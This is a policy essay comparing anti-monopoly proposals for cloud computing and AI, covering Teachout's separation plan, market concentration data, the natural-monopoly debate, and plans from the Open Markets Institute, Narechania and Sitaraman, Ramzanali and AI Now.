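The trend supported Teachout when she wrote her 2025 column. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the cloud market rose from 61 percent to 62 and then 63 over the two years to the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Her "over two-thirds" was a little high by this measure, but narrower measures give larger figures. In 2022 Synergy put the three companies' share of "public cloud" services at 72 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Synergy*.

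The trend has since turned. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, for a combined 61 percent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon lost three points in a year and Google gained three. Total spending rose by 55 percent to $168 billion for the quarter, so Amazon's cloud business still grew quickly.

American merger enforcers measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. These figures give a total of roughly 1,350. The 2023 federal merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so on this measure the cloud market is only moderately concentrated, less so than Teachout's column suggests.

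But a worldwide average is a poor measure of the choices open to a customer who can't leave. A hospital that has built all its software around one provider faces something close to a monopolist, even if many other providers exist. Her complaint about the difficulty of switching is therefore stronger than her complaint about market share.

Two companies entered Synergy's top ten for the first time: SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, with 3 percent of the market, and Anthropic, with 2 percent. They add competition, but they also develop models, so they bring the combination of infrastructure and services that Teachout wants to forbid. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the new entrants to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

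### Is AI a natural monopoly?

There is much more competition among models. Some legal scholars nevertheless think that models may be a natural monopoly, which is a market that one company can supply at a lower cost than two could, because a model is expensive to train and cheap to run. They add that the company with the most users collects the most data, which it can use to improve its model and attract still more users.

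Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both arguments, mainly on the grounds that followers catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib write that the railroads would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century. They concede that the $5 million leaves out the research that made V3 possible, but point out that anyone can now copy the result.

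They also argue that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. By their rough estimate, a company might spend $1 billion training a model and $5 billion running it, and take in more than $10 billion.

This is less convincing. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading developers' large losses mostly to research and growth. But a company that stops doing research soon falls behind, so research is a fixed cost of staying at the frontier, and it costs much more than a single training run.

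Their answer on user data is better. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on users. Customers also have different tastes, and some pay for several models at once.

Open-weight models add to the competitive pressure. Goldstein and Salib write that developers such as Meta and DeepSeek consistently release models that would have led the field six months earlier, and that many of these models are free. OpenAI and Anthropic, both newer companies, have also overtaken Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had money and data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

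Goldstein and Salib conclude that utility regulation would be a disaster for AI models. Because nobody can predict which research will succeed, they want many companies to make large, risky investments, and they think temporary high profits are a useful reward for the winners. This is a strong argument against setting the price of a model, which Teachout has not proposed. It is much weaker against separation, because they deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis.

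Competition from AI has already affected the prospects for break-ups. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that two federal judges found Google held illegal monopolies, one in search and one in advertising technology, but neither broke up the company. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the litigation. Teachout told Congress in 2020 that the courts would not do the job, and these rulings support her prediction.

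### Rivals that share landlords

A defender of Teachout's position can accept nearly everything Goldstein and Salib say about models and still object that competing developers depend on the same few suppliers. DeepSeek, for example, trained its cheap model on Nvidia's chips. In a footnote, Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models, though they take no view on whether that will last.

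The suppliers also own parts of their customers. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026 included money from Amazon and Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib treat such investments as a sign that new companies can raise money, and stress that the large technology companies don't control the start-ups outright. On Teachout's principles, the same deal looks like a problem, because it gives a cloud provider and a chipmaker a stake in a company that relies on them.

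So far there is little sign that cloud companies are shutting rivals out. OpenAI and Anthropic built some of the world's best models on rented computing, much of it from companies with models of their own. That counts against the accusation in Teachout's column. A cloud company may earn more by charging a successful rival rent than by turning it away, as Amazon does with the sellers on its marketplace. Teachout would count the rent as a private tax, but her column doesn't provide the figures on cloud costs and profits needed to prove that it is excessive.

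Chips are the hardest case for separation. Nvidia's most serious challengers include Google, which first designed chips for its own use and now sells complete systems built around them. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. A rule confining Google to search would have kept it out of the chip business. Teachout could reply that Google should now spin off its chip division, which might sell more willingly to Google's rivals. That would preserve the new competitor but leave open where the next one would come from.

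One layer further down, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia and Google. TSMC has long chosen to follow something like a line-of-business rule. It makes chips to other companies' designs and doesn't sell competing designs of its own, which is one reason its customers trust it. This separation removed the conflict of interest, but TSMC still dominates its market. An American statute could do little to restructure a company in Taiwan.

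A financial crash could eliminate much of the present competition. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those that followed the railroad booms could let the dominant companies absorb their weaker rivals unless regulators act first. Developers that lose money every year would be especially exposed, and the companies best placed to buy them would be those that already rent them computers.

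## How do her proposals compare with other anti-monopoly plans for AI?

Teachout's remedies for the cloud take up two sentences of a magazine column. More detailed plans have come from her colleagues at the Open Markets Institute, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and the AI Now Institute. All of them would separate cloud computing from some other business, but they differ on which business and on whether officials should set prices afterwards.

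### What the Open Markets Institute would make companies sell

According to the Open Markets Institute's summary, *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, the plan by Max von Thun and Claire Lavin that Teachout endorsed, would require the dominant technology companies to sell their cloud businesses, which would then run as independent companies. Amazon would keep its shop and Google its search engine. In her column, Teachout writes that the big three must "divest their interests", which is compatible with this plan but much vaguer.

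The institute expects the sale to end two abuses. A company that owns both a cloud and the services running on it can favour its own services, which is the conflict Teachout describes. A company can also use an operating system to tie customers to its cloud. Microsoft could still do this if it sold its AI products but kept Windows and its cloud business.

Teachout says the plan includes "rate regulation". The institute's summary describes something milder, a dedicated regulator that would open the cloud to everyone on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms". A regulator needs some idea of a fair price to enforce one, but it can judge complaints without setting every price in advance. Unlike Teachout, the summary doesn't put utility rules ahead of divestiture.

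She leaves out the parts of the plan that best address her fear of a collapse. The regulator would audit and stress-test cloud companies, much as central banks do with large banks. It would also require them to let customers take their data elsewhere.

The Open Markets Institute linked AI and the cloud in a 2023 report, *AI in the Public Interest*. Its later roadmap with Mozilla calls for structural separation across the whole AI supply chain, according to the institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*. It would accept less in Europe, where von Thun and Colville, in *Taming the Hyperscalers*, ask for "ownership (or functional) separation" of the cloud. Functional separation gives the cloud business its own management but leaves the owner in place, so the owner still profits when the business favours the owner's other products.

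### Where the others would draw the line

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose separating the cloud from the models and applications that run on it. They would let regulators allow a company to combine chips and cloud if doing so improves the service, so Google could keep designing chips for its own data centres.

They would also consider access duties at several layers. Chip designers and manufacturers would have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce, and model developers would have to open their models to other companies on equal terms. Teachout has proposed neither duty. Another option is federated learning, in which several companies improve a shared model while each keeps its own data. This would stop the company with the most users from being the only one to learn from them.

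Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes a sample bill, the "Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act", in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). Starting twelve months after passage, the bill would bar companies that rent out basic computing from owning a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software. The ban would also cover any stake that gives the cloud company sensitive information or influence over strategy, so Amazon might have to give up its $8 billion investment in Anthropic.

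The word "uses" makes this ban very broad. The bill defines the owner of a cloud business as a cloud provider, and it exempts only AI that improves a provider's own operations and isn't offered to customers. Amazon's shop shows customers recommendations chosen by AI, so under a literal reading, the bill would probably force Amazon to give up either the shop or the cloud business. Teachout's single-line rule would have done nearly the same in 2020.

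The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposes several possible separations. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists barring cloud companies from the model market, making the big technology companies sell their clouds, and keeping model developers out of related markets. Another option would bar chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would rule out deals such as Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. The institute also suggests that big technology companies might be barred from owning data centres. It doesn't explain which of these rules it would adopt together, and some of them overlap.

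| Plan | Layers separated | Main duties | Who sets prices | Public provision | Closeness to a statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachout | Cloud from unspecified "interests" | Fair and equal access | A public regulator | None proposed for computing | Two sentences |
| Open Markets Institute | Cloud from the rest of the big technology companies | Equal access, audits, interoperability | The company, on terms a regulator considers fair | Limited, for sensitive data, researchers and start-ups | Policy recommendations |
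| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud from models and applications | Equal access at several layers, published prices, interoperability | The company, or a regulator where needed | Public cloud, public data and co-operatives | Law article without bill text |
| Ramzanali | Cloud from models, applications and online software | Equal treatment, published prices, free data transfer | The company | None in the bill | Complete sample bill |
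| AI Now Institute | Several options, from chips to applications | No favouring of own products | The company | None in this toolkit | List of options |

### A start-up that rents from its rival

Suppose a start-up trains a model on computing power it rents from Amazon, which sells its own Nova models. The start-up might wait longer for scarce chips than Amazon's own researchers do, or pay more than a larger customer. Amazon could learn from the start-up's usage which products are selling. To leave, the start-up would have to spend months rewriting software and pay a fee to move its data out.

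Under Teachout's plan, a regulator would control what Amazon charges the start-up and require Amazon to treat it like any other customer. Amazon would later have to sell part of its business, but it is unclear from her column whether the start-up would then rent its infrastructure from a new owner or face a new competitor.

Under the Open Markets Institute's plan, the start-up would rent computing from an independent cloud company instead of Amazon. The institute's summary doesn't assign Amazon's Nova models to either company. If Amazon kept them, its researchers would become ordinary customers of the cloud company. If the models went with the cloud business, the start-up would still be renting from a rival and would depend on the regulator for fair treatment.

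Narechania and Sitaraman would take the models away from the cloud company and make it publish its prices. The start-up could also move to a public cloud if the government built one, and common technical standards would make the move cheaper. But Narechania and Sitaraman might also impose duties on the start-up, which could have to serve its own competitors on equal terms if other businesses came to build on its model.

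Ramzanali's bill would help the start-up most in the short run. The cloud company couldn't use private information about its customers to plan competing products, and it couldn't charge for moving data out. If the cloud company broke these rules, the start-up could sue for three times its losses without waiting for an agency to act.

The same bill would ban the free credits that cloud companies give new customers and the discounts they give large ones. Ramzanali considers both anticompetitive, and credits do encourage a young company to build everything around one provider before it has paid anything. Still, a start-up with little money might prefer a year of free computing to a guarantee that every customer pays the same price.

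AI Now's rules would remove Amazon from either the cloud or the model market. They would also bar the start-up from taking money from Nvidia and, if it became a successful model developer, might keep it out of applications. Keeping it out of applications would protect the businesses that depend on its model, but would also take away one way to earn back its training costs.

### Does separation replace regulation?

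Narechania and Sitaraman think separation needs regulation, because a cloud company that owns no models can still turn customers away, charge them different prices or charge all of them too much. They also think access rules work badly on their own, partly because customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

This is the most convincing position, and it agrees with Teachout's 2020 view that separation was necessary but not sufficient. Ramzanali also wants both, though he thinks each would do some good alone.

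*New British Antitrust Legislation Provide Model for U.S. Tech Regulation*, a post on the website of the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology, recommends British-style conduct rules over long efforts to break up monopolies after they have done their damage. This objection is stronger against antitrust lawsuits than against a statute with a twelve-month deadline, although the companies would surely spend years challenging that statute in court.

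Ramzanali's bill has a more serious gap. It exempts companies that build data centres only for their own use, as Meta does, and he concedes that this leaves some vertical integration untouched. Google could therefore comply by keeping its models and the data centres that run them but no longer renting computing to others, which would leave start-ups with one fewer supplier.

Ramzanali expects companies to find selling more attractive than that. He notes that investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts, and that an independent cloud company might win customers who won't rent from a competitor. This is plausible for Amazon, whose retail business doesn't need to own a cloud business, but less so for Google, which needs enormous computing capacity for its own models and may not want to sell it.

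A duty to serve everyone also conflicts with keeping dangerous customers out. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, object that Amazon could decide alone to suspend the social network Parler after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Yet Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that the government could keep AI away from bad actors by making cloud companies liable for what their customers do, or by licensing those customers, though they acknowledge that such checks could make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to verify the identity of certain foreign customers, a narrower check that is easier to reconcile with equal access.

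### Should the law accept very large clouds?

Selling Amazon's cloud business would change who owns it without making it smaller. Ramzanali would keep basic computing and the programming tools sold with it in one company, because he thinks nobody can cleanly separate them today. The Open Markets Institute describes the cloud as "a single integrated system" and wants governments to regulate it as one, but it would also steer public contracts away from the three largest providers.

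Nie and colleagues are the most open about accepting scale. They describe public utilities as "essentially legal monopolies" under government oversight, and would start by having state utility commissions regulate the cloud. This is Croly's approach, and Teachout's own complaints about electricity commissions count against it. State commissions would also struggle to regulate a service that a data centre in Virginia provides to customers in every state.

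Narechania and Sitaraman focus more than Teachout does on creating alternatives. They want a public cloud to compete with the private ones, and they cite Japan, which was building a public supercomputer for AI companies. They warn that the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers computing power, could end up buying it from the same three companies.

They also propose a research cloud that universities, non-profits and government would own as a co-operative. Some American canals and turnpikes worked similarly in the early nineteenth century. Their charters limited the votes of large shareholders, which left control with the merchants and farmers who used them. Of all these ideas, the co-operative is perhaps the closest to Brandeis's thinking, because it spreads ownership instead of having a commission supervise a monopoly. It also resembles the local public power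 that Teachout supports for electricity.

Models are a harder case for utility rules. Narechania has argued elsewhere that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, which Goldstein and Salib deny. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the case for making model developers serve all comers is much weaker. Narechania and Sitaraman reply to a related argument, that freely available models will keep the market competitive. They write that those models still run on chips and cloud services whose owner can promote its own model instead. This is a good reason to regulate the cloud, but it doesn't show that models need the same regulation.

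### Can anyone set a price for computing power?

Sceptics argue that AI changes too quickly for utility rules. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry doesn't, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. Events since 2024 support their argument more strongly on the cloud, where the same three companies still lead, than on models, where the leaders have changed repeatedly.

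Another doubt is whether AI services are uniform enough for rules designed for telephone calls. Nie and colleagues concede that states ran into legal trouble when they tried to make search engines and social networks common carriers, partly because each user gets a different service. But they reply that computing power is uniform and easy to meter.

That is only partly true. Amazon's cloud business lists 356 products, and Narechania and Sitaraman observe that providers are moving away from a standard commodity towards specialised services. A kilowatt-hour is the same from any power station, but this year's chip does far more work in an hour than one from three years ago. An official can still check that two customers pay the same price for the same chip, but would find it much harder to decide what that price should be.

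Regulated prices depend heavily on how long a chip is expected to stay useful. If a regulator spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip over six years, customers pay $5,000 a year for it, before electricity and profit. Over three years, they pay $10,000 a year. If the regulator assumes six years and the chip is obsolete in three, the cloud company loses half its investment and will be reluctant to buy the next one. If the regulator assumes three and the chip lasts six, customers pay $10,000 a year instead of $5,000.

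American telephone regulators faced this problem after 1996, when Congress made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. The Federal Communications Commission based the price on what an efficient network would cost to build with current technology. The local companies objected that they would never recover what they had spent, because costs kept falling. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld the method, partly because regulators could allow for faster depreciation and greater risk. So regulators can legally set prices in a fast-changing industry, but companies can dispute each of those allowances.

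Narechania and Sitaraman explain that rate-setting should hold prices down while leaving investors a reasonable return, but they don't offer a formula for pricing computing power. Ramzanali's bill avoids the problem by letting each company choose its own prices, provided it publishes them and charges similar customers the same. He offers the bill as proof that legislation on the subject is not "too technically complex". It shows that the rules can be drafted, but a court would still have to decide when two customers with different needs are "similarly situated".

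Publishing prices can raise them when there are few sellers, because each can see at once whether the others have cut theirs. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that concrete producers actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20 percent. Ramzanali's ban on exit fees would put downward pressure on prices by making it easier for customers to leave. That may keep prices down, but if it doesn't, his bill gives no agency the power to lower them.

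### From proposals to legislation

Congress has enacted none of these plans. Ramzanali thinks the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would probably have covered the three big cloud businesses, but it lapsed. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on competition among online platforms, and industry again opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

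Pramila Jayapal, who sponsored the 2021 separation bill, offers the closest political match to Teachout's principles. In late November 2026 she proposed a framework that would license AI companies through federal charters, split AI from the big technology platforms and give unions and the public seats on company boards (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). It would also require safety testing (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026).

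Teachout cited the Glass-Steagall Act to Congress in 2020 as a precedent for separating technology companies, and Jayapal now applies the same model to AI. The charters could themselves restrict companies to certain lines of business, as federal law has confined nationally chartered banks to "the business of banking" since 1863. The present Congress ends in January 2027, so any bill would have to pass in the next one.

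The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes conduct rules on companies designated as "gatekeepers", and its scope includes cloud computing. It has been "largely inoperative" there, according to the foreword to Manganelli's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers. Von Thun and Colville want the Commission to move faster and to investigate Google too. Designation would impose duties about fair conduct, but the companies would still own their clouds.
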